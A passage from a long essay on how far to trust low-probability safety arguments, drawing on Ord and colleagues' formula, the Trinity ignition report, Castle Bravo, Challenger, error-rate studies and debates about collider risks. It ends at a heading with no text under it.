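Conservative assumptions mainly protect against wrong inputs. In the worked example, suppose the scientists replace every uncertain quantity with the worst value the data allow, and their reported probability rises tenfold, to one in a hundred million. The minister's estimate rises only from 1.001 in a million to 1.01 in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, and the conservative assumptions leave the chance of a flaw unchanged.

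Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, another example in the paper, shows that even a cautious figure from a flawed calculation can be far too low. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years. Someone cautious, who wanted the oldest age consistent with his analysis, would have chosen 40 million. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times greater. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about.

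Conservative assumptions still help, because they can leave a margin so large that a moderate error does no harm. By the figures in the 1946 report, the Trinity bomb was too weak to ignite the air by a factor of about 150 million, so a misplaced decimal point would not have changed the conclusion. A large margin lowers the chance that an error is big enough to matter, but it can't help much if the error was analysing the wrong process.

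### What a second argument adds

Ord and colleagues argue that a second argument, if it is independent of the first, still reduces the risk, because the minister is left without a sound argument only if both are flawed. They are replying to people who conclude that the situation is hopeless because every new argument could be flawed as well. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the residual probability still at one in a thousand, the risk from error falls to one in a billion. Adding the reported one in a billion gives a total of about two in a billion, which is 500 times lower than with one argument.

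Most of that gain depends on the arguments being independent. Suppose both rely on a common assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false. Each argument still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, but if the assumption is false, both fail. This raises the minister's total to about one in ten million, fifty times what it would be with independent arguments. A third and fourth argument that made the same assumption would barely lower it.

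Some years earlier, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) used the same formula in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* to study "two-legged" arguments, in which two separate lines of reasoning support one claim. The safety case for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had used such an argument. One leg might be a long series of tests, and the other a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

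In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a single argument leaves a 10% doubt about the claim even if all its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that at least one is false. They pessimistically treat the claim as false in that case. The total doubt is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so an engineer can be 81% confident. A second argument of the same quality raises her confidence to 89.1% if both sets of assumptions fail together 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent, and to 85.5% if they fail together 5% of the time. If they always fail together, her confidence stays at 81%.

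Gathering more evidence of the same kind has a similar limit. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that 4,603 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, provided that the tests resemble real use. If an engineer is only 99% sure that they do, her doubt that the system is this reliable roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. A million more tests would not bring that doubt below 1%, because they would all depend on the same assumption.

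Two arguments are probably independent less often than they appear to be. Bloomfield and Littlewood observe that discovering one false assumption should make us trust the others less, because it suggests that we don't understand the system well. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that independence has proved "extremely elusive" between different versions of the same software, and suspect that the same may be true of arguments. In one of their reasonably plausible examples, a second argument cuts the doubt to a third. In others, an entirely supportive second argument leaves the expert less confident, although Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

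Weaver and Wood's 1979 study was a second argument about the atmosphere, but it was partly dependent on the first. Its model and calculations were new, but its nuclear theory was much the same. Weapons designers' trouble with deuterium is more independent evidence because it doesn't rest on equations.

Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to find errors before they matter. Other people can repeat the calculations, and other teams can study the question using different theories and models. They also support the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for two teams: a "blue team" that assesses the risk as objectively as it can, and a "red team" of devil's advocates that tries to show the danger is real. They think such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That seems optimistic if both teams learned their physics from the same textbooks, though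 a red team might well have pressed the point about the flat front.

### Objections to the argument

To find how much a possible flaw in a safety argument adds to the risk, the chance of a flaw has to be multiplied by the residual probability, which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. An example from a blog reader shows how much depends on the residual probability. Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, posted the paper's abstract on his security blog, where several readers criticized it. One pointed out that a flaw in a safety argument means only that nobody has proved the thing safe. If he published a paper arguing that a pink unicorn would not impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he would not therefore face a 1-in-10,000 chance of impalement. He is right, and Ord and colleagues don't claim otherwise, because the residual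 probability for unicorns is almost zero.

A more serious objection is that Ord and colleagues have shown only that the minister should be more uncertain, not that she should raise her estimate, since the true risk could as easily be lower than the report's figure. They accept that this objection would be good for an arbitrary estimate, but a reported probability of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the residual probability were zero, the minister's estimate would fall by one part in a thousand, but if it were one in a thousand, her estimate would be multiplied by about a thousand. For the same reason, very high estimates should be lowered, so an engineer who calculates that a rocket is 99.9999% certain to work should be less sure than that.

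This reply seems correct, but it assumes that the residual probability is higher than the reported one. Ord and colleagues say that practically any value would be higher, which is plausible for a danger that serious physicists have proposed but not for the unicorn. The minister therefore needs some reason to think that her case is more like the physicists' danger than the unicorn.

Another of Schneier's readers complained that both unknowns are nearly impossible to determine, so no real analysis is possible. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are most unlikely to be available in practice. But if the minister ignores the unknowns and repeats the report's one in a billion as her own estimate, she is acting as if the argument could not be wrong, or as if a flaw would make no difference. Either assumption is much bolder than a guess of one in a thousand. She can also work with a rough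 guess. If she finds 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible as the chance of a flaw, she can use their average, which is about 1 in 200.

Then there is the obvious retort that the argument applies to itself. Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too, and they say so. They suppose, "very pessimistically", that there is a 90% chance that their own reasoning is wrong and that the minister should simply believe the report. She would then have a 90% chance that the right figure is one in a billion and a 10% chance that it is one in a million:

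0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001.

That is one in ten million, a tenth of what their method gives but still a hundred times the report's figure. They conclude that even serious doubt about their method should not change the estimate by more than a factor of ten. This is true for 90% doubt, but someone 99% sure that the method is wrong would estimate about one in ninety million, which is still eleven times the report's figure.

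The self-application reply works for the same reason as the reply about symmetry. In an average of a tiny number and a much larger one, the larger one dominates unless its weight is also tiny. A critic who thinks the one-in-a-million figure has no basis won't find the reply very convincing, because she won't grant the figure a 10% chance of being right. She disputes the value that Ord and colleagues chose for the residual probability.

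### Later responses

Legal scholars have been readier to adopt the argument than to criticize it. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Eric Johnson argues that the upper bound on the risk from a collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. This is an upper bound because it in effect assumes that a flaw would make disaster certain. In the worked example, the estimated risk is one in a million, but the upper bound is about one in a thousand. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, proposes that courts in such cases carry out a "qualitative meta-analysis", which would let a judge assess how far to trust an analysis without redoing the physics.

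Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, considers an exotic theory that is probably wrong but would make catastrophe very likely if it were right. He calls this partly opposite to the situation that worries Ord and colleagues, in which a well-established theory might be wrong. The same formula covers both, because a true rival theory is one way the accepted argument can fail. If the minister gives such a theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and the theory makes disaster certain, it adds one in a million to her estimate, as much as the possibility of error did in the worked example. Ćirković finds no simple answer to how to treat such theories, and he believes they are more common than people assume.

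There may be a great many such unknowns, and a minister who worried about each in turn would never approve anything. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, thinks that simple assurances like those physicists once gave about colliders would meet much stronger resistance today. But he also warns against being swayed too quickly by a minute probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Before acting on such a product, he wants at least a reliable lower bound on the probability and a survey of other hypotheses that look just as threatening. An illustrative probability of one in a thousand for each unknown is not such a bound. For the chance of a flaw, at least, the minister can look at how often careful scientists have been wrong.

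## How often are careful calculations wrong?

Ord and colleagues used a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw only to illustrate their formula. They also gathered evidence that real arguments fail at least that often, drawing on well-known failures and on error rates in hospitals, journals and computing. Their most alarming case is the Castle Bravo bomb test, because outstanding physicists misjudged it even though they knew that lives depended on their figures.

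### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, scientists from Los Alamos exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6, and Ord and colleagues as 4 to 8. By any of these accounts, the bomb was at least about twice as powerful as its designers expected.

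The usual explanation concerns the fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. Lithium has two stable forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 can produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly counted on this reaction but assumed that the lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium in the bomb, would do nothing. Fast neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, and this supposedly accounts for the unexpected extra yield. Ord and colleagues rely on this explanation. So does the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*, where he adds that he is glad physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than about the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

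The story is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern weapons codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The story was believable because physicists' estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, and the calculations before the test had treated lithium-7's reactions very crudely. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the error was elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they think nobody may ever fully know.

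So for decades, experts, including some at Los Alamos, repeated a wrong explanation of the Castle Bravo error. A risk analyst who had learned the standard lesson from it would have rechecked her list of nuclear reactions and might have missed the actual fault.

The yield was also less of a surprise than most accounts suggest. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), cites a telegram that the designers sent to the test's scientific leaders eleven days beforehand. It put the most probable yield well below 15 megatons and the maximum at about 15, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already used an even higher limit to set the safe distances for aircraft, and Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the maximum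 prediction as 6 megatons, but the telegram makes the official history more convincing.

The most harmful mistake was about fallout. Radioactive debris came down on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the atolls would have been contaminated even if the bomb had performed as expected, because the height and shape of a mushroom cloud don't depend strongly on the yield. A 7-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud much like Bravo's.

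Before Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, planners put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship as a precaution. Mike seemed to leave puzzlingly little fallout, so the planners of Bravo decided that they could leave the islanders where they were. Wellerstein explains that Mike had in fact produced a great deal of fallout, but it blew out over the open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands.

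Whether Bravo counts as a failed calculation therefore depends on which claim is meant. The best estimate of the yield was wrong by a factor of two or more. The upper bound was correct, but the actual yield came very close to it. The assurance that the islanders were safe was wrong, and would have been wrong even if the yield estimate had been accurate.

### Kelvin, the Mars orbiter and Challenger

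Ord and colleagues' main example of a failure of theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which left out radioactive heat because it was not yet known. They point out that the same omission today would be a failure of modelling, because physicists now know about radioactive heat and ought to include it. A good reviewer may notice that a model leaves out a known process, but not that the theory everyone learned has a gap.

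NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter to a confusion of units, although the physics was well understood. Some errors of this kind are harder to find because they have no effect under ordinary conditions. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard libraries that programmers used for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very large lists. A calculation about the end of the world is likely to use formulas and programs in ranges where nobody has used them before. Errors can persist even in simple tasks. Biologists gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, instead of 46, for more than thirty years.

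The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Price recounts that NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote an appendix to the commission's report, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

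At the managers' rate, NASA would have lost a shuttle about once every 274 years if it had launched one every day. The engineers' estimate of the risk per launch was a thousand times higher, so even one accident is strong evidence for their figure over the managers'. But a risk that managers "aimed for" sounds more like a target than the result of a calculation, so *Challenger* is weak evidence of how often careful calculations fail.

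The Challenger disaster does show that a careful estimate may not reach a minister. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned their managers about the seals six months before the disaster. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

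### Counting the errors

These stories show that careful people make serious mistakes, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the calculations that went right. To estimate one, Ord and colleagues use studies that searched a whole body of work for errors.

One such study used MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles from more than 5,000 journals, and found that journals had formally withdrawn about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Prominent journals get more scrutiny than obscure ones, so the study also used a statistical model to estimate the withdrawal rate if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top tier. The estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which is 16 to 160 times the raw rate.

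Some of those papers were fraudulent rather than mistaken. A separate study found that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. If that share applies here, the modelled rate for honest mistakes is about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 160. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone noticing or withdrawing it. That seems right for biomedicine, although the estimate depends heavily on the model of scrutiny, which could be wrong.

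Ord and colleagues use studies of hospital drug charts to estimate how often people make arithmetic mistakes. The studies found errors on 1.2% to 31% of the occasions when staff gave a drug, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of the errors involved the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues reason that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check, but not by many orders of magnitude. They estimate one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

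This is a guess, and perhaps a harsh one. A nurse on a busy ward can give the wrong dose because she misread a chart, which isn't a mathematical error at all. But a risk analysis may contain a lot of calculations, and small chances add up. If each of n steps has an independent chance p of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The conclusion of one of the safety papers on particle colliders depends on about thirty steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.3%. With Ord and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,000, it is 3%.

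Other counts are much higher. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88% of them. That figure is not a good estimate of the chance that a safety report is worthless, because most spreadsheets get little checking and many of their errors presumably make no difference.

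A more recent case is harder to dismiss because experts had checked the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that tests how well AI systems do mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised a thorough human review. It released a new version on 12 June, and reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that 42% of the problems had errors. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12.

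FrontierMath problems are an unforgiving test because each is meant to have one exact answer, which leaves no margin for even a small mistake. Nobody's life depended on getting them right, either. Still, checking by experts was much less reliable than it seemed, and the extent of the errors became clear only after someone searched the whole collection. In the retraction study too, the number of known errors depended a great deal on how hard people had looked.

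### Do these rates apply to a report on the end of the world?

The minister's report is a scientific paper, a long chain of calculations, a safety assessment, and an argument by physicists about something nobody has tried. Each of these categories has its own error rate, and the rates above range from 6 in 100,000 to 88%. A probability based on past cases depends on which ones we count, and we can't determine which ones to count from the cases alone. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

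Famous failures are an especially bad sample for estimating how often careful calculations are wrong, because people write books about them and forget the successes. For example, hardly anyone cites the reassurances about a tsunami and global cooling given before the Mike test of 1952, because they proved correct. The test's designers expected a yield of about 10 megatons and got 10.4. That September, before the test, a group including oceanographers and engineers met in Chicago to consider whether the explosion could cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami. The oceanographers would not rule out a destructive wave if a landslide happened, but the meeting agreed that a landslide was too unlikely to justify any major change of plan. Two other researchers studied whether dust from the explosion might cool the whole Earth, and found no appreciable chance of it. There was no tsunami and no perceptible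 effect on the climate.

Counting good outcomes has the opposite fault, though. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and then nothing happens to reveal the flaw, so the minister will miss it if she counts only disasters. Mike looked like a success for fallout too, and that false success helped persuade the planners to leave people on the atolls during Bravo.

Many errors don't undermine the conclusion that a catastrophe is implausible. Examples are a rounding error in the fourth decimal place and an error that makes the danger look greater than it is. How many of the other errors matter depends largely on the safety margin, which was enormous for the Trinity test. If a thirty-step analysis has a 3% chance of containing a mistake, and one mistake in ten undermines the conclusion, the chance of such a mistake is 0.3%. The one in ten is only an illustration, and it would be too low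 for an argument with a thin margin.

Error rates also differ between fields, and most of the retraction and hospital evidence comes from medicine. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Physicists' theories are very well tested, and the repulsion between nuclei that made Bethe so confident is much better established than a statistical link between a diet and a disease. This advantage shrinks when the calculation concerns conditions that nobody has produced before. Bravo's designers were working in the hard sciences and already had a successful test, but their prediction of the yield was still wrong by a factor of two.

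A safety report about the end of the world gets far more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. If that scrutiny is real, it is probably the best reason to expect a lower error rate. At Los Alamos, colleagues checked one another's work, but secrecy limited the scrutiny. High stakes don't guarantee accuracy, since hospital staff know that a wrong dose can kill and still make dosing errors. Readers later found mistakes even in the public safety reports on particle colliders.

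High stakes can also bias how people check calculations. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants. Suppose a laboratory has spent ten years building a machine and its physicists calculate that it is dangerous. They will recheck the calculation repeatedly before giving up the machine. If an error makes the machine look safe, they have much less reason to look for it. An opponent of the machine has the reverse bias, which is one reason to let opponents see the calculations.

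### A usable range

None of this evidence measures what the minister wants to know, but it does narrow the range. It seems reasonable to put the chance of a serious flaw between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a single careful analysis of a new danger that colleagues have checked but no independent team has redone. The adjusted retraction rates mostly fall within that range, and so does the chance of a slip that invalidates a thirty-step calculation, after a generous allowance for harmless slips. Neither figure fully accounts for a mistaken model or a gap in the theory, so it would be rash to assume that the true chance is at the lower end.

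The minister should raise her estimate of the chance of error to several per cent if the argument is long, its margin is thin, or the science is unsettled. She could reasonably lower it to about 1 in 10,000 if the argument is short, rests on well-tested physics, and has an enormous margin, and if people who wanted to find a mistake have tried and failed.

The historical record is too small to show that analyses of catastrophic risk are almost never wrong. To be 95% sure from experience alone that arguments of some kind fail less than once in 10,000 times, we would need about 30,000 of them, all known to be sound, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Scientists have produced only a handful of serious analyses of whether an experiment could end the world. Anyone who claims an error rate that low for such an analysis needs other support, such as a second argument that doesn't share the first one's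 assumptions.

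## How likely is catastrophe if the reassuring argument fails?

Suppose the minister accepts that a careful analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious undetected flaw. Her risk then depends on the residual probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and most of the disagreement about their argument concerns this probability.

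Ord and colleagues illustrate how low the figure would have to be for a particle collider. They suppose that society would accept a thousand expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, and they generously put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 10,000. The residual probability must then be no higher than

1,000 / (6,500,000,000 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%.

They think it would be "overly bold" to go below that without a substantive argument. A sceptic would say that anyone who gives the end of the world a chance as high as 0.15% is the one who needs an argument.

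### Where belief falls back to

Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) describes a hypothetical computer model that gives a politician more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure than that, because programmers make mistakes. But a bug in the program would only remove the reason to think the politician will win, without giving any reason to think he will lose, so the odds would be about 50%. Likewise, if a man hallucinated an angel announcing the same figure, his story shouldn't move anyone away from 50%.

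A flawed proof of safety is likewise not evidence that a catastrophe will happen. The minister's estimate of the risk returns to what it would have been without the proof, and hardly anyone would start with a 50% chance that the world will end.

This also limits how far one argument can lower our estimate of the danger. Alexander says the limit is a factor of a hundred for an argument we trust only 99%, even if its conclusion is that the chance is one in 10²⁰. If the minister would have put the danger at one in a million without the argument, it can't lower her estimate below about one in a hundred million.

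Repeated failure to prove an experiment safe is much stronger evidence of danger than a single slip in one proof, which somebody can usually mend. Suppose that capable physicists would find a sound proof for nine in ten safe experiments and for none of the dangerous ones. If they keep trying and every proof fails, the minister's estimate of the danger should rise from one in a million to about one in 100,000.

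### Direction and margin

A flaw can lead to catastrophe only if it errs in the dangerous direction and is larger than the safety margin. (An analyst who has already left out harmless slips when estimating the chance of a flaw must not discount them a second time here.)

The fusion rate of nitrogen was the least certain number in the atmospheric ignition calculation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a value so high that the true rate could have been much further below it than above it. But if the true rate had been twice their value, their safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to 0.8, low enough for the burning to sustain itself.

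Even then, Trinity would have been too weak to ignite the air unless the physicists had also been wrong about the energy by a factor of about 150 million.

Suppose that half of all errors are in the dangerous direction, and that errors become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Then about one error in 300 million would have been both dangerous and large enough for catastrophe, which required an error of a factor of 150 million. That estimate deserves little weight, because ordinary mistakes don't produce errors of that size. Such an error would more likely come from a process that everyone had missed, such as a way of igniting the air that needed far less heat, and this possibility accounted for nearly all of the remaining probability of catastrophe at Trinity.

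The weak point of their model was the assumption of a flat front, which supported the claim that the burning would die out once it had started. That did not matter much for Trinity, because the explosion was too weak to start the burning.

A safety margin has to be judged against the likely error in the calculation. Sam Cohen, who worked at Los Alamos and later invented the neutron bomb, describes in his memoirs a talk Teller gave there on the hydrogen bomb. Someone asked whether the bomb would burn up the atmosphere, and Teller answered that they were safe by about a factor of ten. When someone else asked how accurate the nuclear data were, Teller replied with a broad smile that they might be off by a factor of ten. Cohen adds that later measurements and calculations showed the real margin to be much larger.

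### Putting a number on it

One way to estimate the residual probability is to count the things that would all have to be true for the disaster to happen. Some people feared that a collider might produce a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Kent lists five conditions for this:

- strange matter is stable;
- lumps of it can be stable with a negative charge;
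- the collider can produce such lumps;
- a lump can survive the collisions that slow it down in ordinary matter;
- it then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

If each of the five conditions had a 1-in-10 chance and all were independent, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. But Kent says the last two would be plausible if the first three were true. If those two each had even odds, the chance would be 1 in 4,000, or 25 times higher. The minister must also avoid reusing the argument that failed. If the flaw is in the theory that made stable strange matter look unlikely, she can no longer count that condition as unlikely.

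People also point out that earlier scares came to nothing. Kent reviews three of them: the burning atmosphere, the strangelets, and a collapse of the vacuum, in which a collision would tip empty space into a different state and destroy all ordinary matter. How much reassurance can three false alarms give? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer to this kind of question in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance p of catastrophe, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n trials without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one brings a catastrophe is

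∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. Three false alarms give 1 in 5, and even a hundred would give only 1 in 102, nowhere near one in a billion.

The rule gives a 1-in-5 chance that the next feared technology will end the world, which presumably nobody believes. The figure is so high because the rule starts by assigning a 50% chance of catastrophe to the first trial. The minister could start much lower, as if she had seen one catastrophe in a million trials. Three more safe trials would then move her estimate from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,003. The short record changes either starting estimate very little, so a tiny probability has to come from what she knows about how the disaster would happen.

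A longer record can mislead in other ways. More than 2,000 nuclear explosions have not ignited the air, so the rule of succession gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for the next one. That is far too high, because the rule treats the explosions as separate draws when the same physics governs all of them. The record is also biased, since nobody would be alive to count an explosion that had ignited the air.

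Total ignorance about a mechanism is not a good reason for the minister to give it a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. If she gave 50% to each of strangelets, the collapse of the vacuum and a dozen other disasters, and treated them as independent, she would have to put the chance of surviving all fourteen at less than 1 in 10,000.

Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would produce microscopic black holes. One of Alexander's readers argued that the theory that suggests they might form also implies that they evaporate. If the whole theory is wrong, we lose the reassurance, but also the reason to expect black holes. This seems right, but the minister should worry more about the possibility that the theory is only partly wrong, and black holes form but don't evaporate.

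If the reassuring argument fails, a probability of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million seems defensible for a danger that serious scientists have proposed but that depends on several unproven conditions. Three independent conditions, each with a chance of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, would give that range. The probability should be much higher if the mechanism involves only known processes and the safety margin is small.

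### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues address the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, because if every argument might be flawed, nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that the world would end because someone did not drop it, and the expected losses from the two choices balance out.

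The two risks have to balance very closely. If dropping the pencil were just one chance in a billion more likely to kill everyone than holding it, dropping it would cause eight more expected deaths, too many to accept for the sake of dropping a pencil. Nobody can compare probabilities that finely, but the reply requires only that we have no reason to think either risk is greater, and for a pencil we have no such reason.

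Cases between the pencil and the bomb are less clear. Another of Alexander's readers asked, mockingly, whether we also need to calculate the existential risk of running encryption software, since mathematicians would just assume that mathematics can't destroy the world. The reply about the pencil works here too, because nobody has suggested how encryption software could destroy the world. But anyone can invent a mechanism, and Ord and colleagues offer no test of which ones are plausible. A workable test is whether accepted theory allows the mechanism, so that only a calculation can rule it out. By that test, Teller's 1942 suggestion that a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere needed a calculation, while the pencil doesn't need one.

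Once a mechanism for catastrophe is judged plausible, acting and not acting no longer look equally risky, because a strangelet could come from running the collider but not from leaving it switched off. Sometimes holding back could also lead to disaster, for example if the research might produce a defence against some other catastrophe, and then the minister has to weigh the two risks.

Ord and colleagues also claim that their method could give wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. That is too strong, because a minister who puts a badly chosen residual probability into their formula will get a bad answer even if decision theory is sound.

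### Lottery tickets

People sometimes assign tiny probabilities correctly. Ord and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, with observing that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. So why shouldn't physicists be equally good at estimating such probabilities?

Alexander explains why a possible flaw doesn't matter in a lottery. Suppose Bob is one of a billion players. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anybody else, so his chance is one in a billion whether or not the draw is fair. The residual probability equals the reported probability, so allowing for error doesn't change the estimate.

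This works because a lottery has a complete list of outcomes, one of which must happen, and no reason to favour any of them. The sellers can also check their figures against past draws, and they would go broke if they were badly wrong. A novel risk has none of these features. Physicists who put the chance of disaster at one in a billion haven't listed a billion equally likely outcomes and found that one is a disaster. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. He suspects that when an expert says "a million to one" without accident statistics or a precisely confirmed model, the real odds are more like twenty to one, though he admits that this is not an exact conversion.

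Even a lottery calculation can leave out a way to win. Alexander imagines a commissioner who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. The chance of that is probably greater than one in a billion, so if a share of the jackpot counts as winning, most of Bob's chance of winning comes from this possibility.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander distinguishes an argument's "internal" confidence, which is the probability it gives, from the "external" confidence, which is the probability we should hold after allowing for flaws in the argument. His most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the chance of a living cell assembling itself at random was one in 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶, and concluded that God almost certainly made it. The arithmetic may well be right, but biologists don't think cells arose by 60,000 proteins falling together at random, so the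 figure has little to do with the question.

Alexander's critics worried about how people would use the distinction, though few disputed the distinction itself. One had studied a much-publicised murder case in detail and arrived at a probability of 1 in 1,000. Others on the forum called this overconfident, in his view merely because the number was small. Alexander replied that he doubted anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. Another reader pointed out that a judge doesn't need to be that good at hard cases if she can tell which ones are easy. He thought a person with a calculator could say whether each of the first thousand odd numbers is prime and make at most one mistake.

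Bethe considered atmospheric ignition an easy case, but people can be wrong about which cases are easy, as Kelvin was about the age of the Earth. If a modern physicist has learned from Kelvin's mistakes and expects to do better, Alexander thinks we should compare her with past scientists who had also studied their predecessors' mistakes. He notes that Kelvin may have been one of them.

The most damaging criticism came from a reader who accepted that if an argument is flawed, we should return to the probability we assigned before reading it, but added that on strange questions that probability can be extreme. If the minister thought a disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance before she read any analysis, a flaw in the analysis gives her little reason for alarm. Alexander's distinction doesn't show that her initial estimate is wrong, and he accepts that the distinction is not a general argument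 against very high confidence.

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky's *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008) had compared the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition with the safety review for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. Yudkowsky admired the older report because its authors worked through the physics, marked their extrapolations and reached their conclusion at the end. The RHIC review opened with a non-technical summary of its conclusions and left the physics to appendices. Its main author, Robert Jaffe, later said that no scientist who understood the physics had thought there was the slightest threat. Yudkowsky called the review "a work of public relations" and said reading it had made him no more certain that the collider was safe.

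Yudkowsky's complaint affects the residual probability. If a committee would have written the same reassuring report whether or not the danger was real, the report is not evidence of safety, and the minister's estimate should stay where it was before she read it. Yudkowsky distrusted the review but still thought the collider's danger was tiny, because he was convinced by the argument that cosmic rays cause more powerful collisions in nature all the time.

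The comparison makes the older report look more candid than it was. Yudkowsky quotes it as admitting a "distinct possibility" that the air might burn in some other way, but its actual wording is "distant probability", a much smaller concession. It was also written thirteen months after Trinity, when candour could no longer delay the test. Yudkowsky concluded that only a classified report, kept from the public for fifty years, could be honest. One of his readers replied that the bomb physicists could be frank because a military project would get its money anyway. Another pointed out that society can't decide whether the risk is worth taking if it never sees the assessment.

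### Bethe's refusal

In the message that Gottfried passed on to Kent in 2000, Bethe held that the 1946 analysis of atmospheric ignition was definitive. He thought that nobody could say anything meaningful about the probability of ignition, since there is no plausible way to reach the conditions for it.

This is reasonable as a claim about the physics. If the analysis is right, the chance of ignition is zero rather than very small. But the minister is uncertain whether the analysis is right, and her degree of belief in that is meaningful. Bethe thought Compton's figure of three in a million was much too high, which suggests that he considered some figures more accurate than others. Bethe knew the physics well enough to treat the remaining probability as zero, while for Compton it also depended on how far he trusted Bethe.

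## Were the particle colliders shown to be safe?

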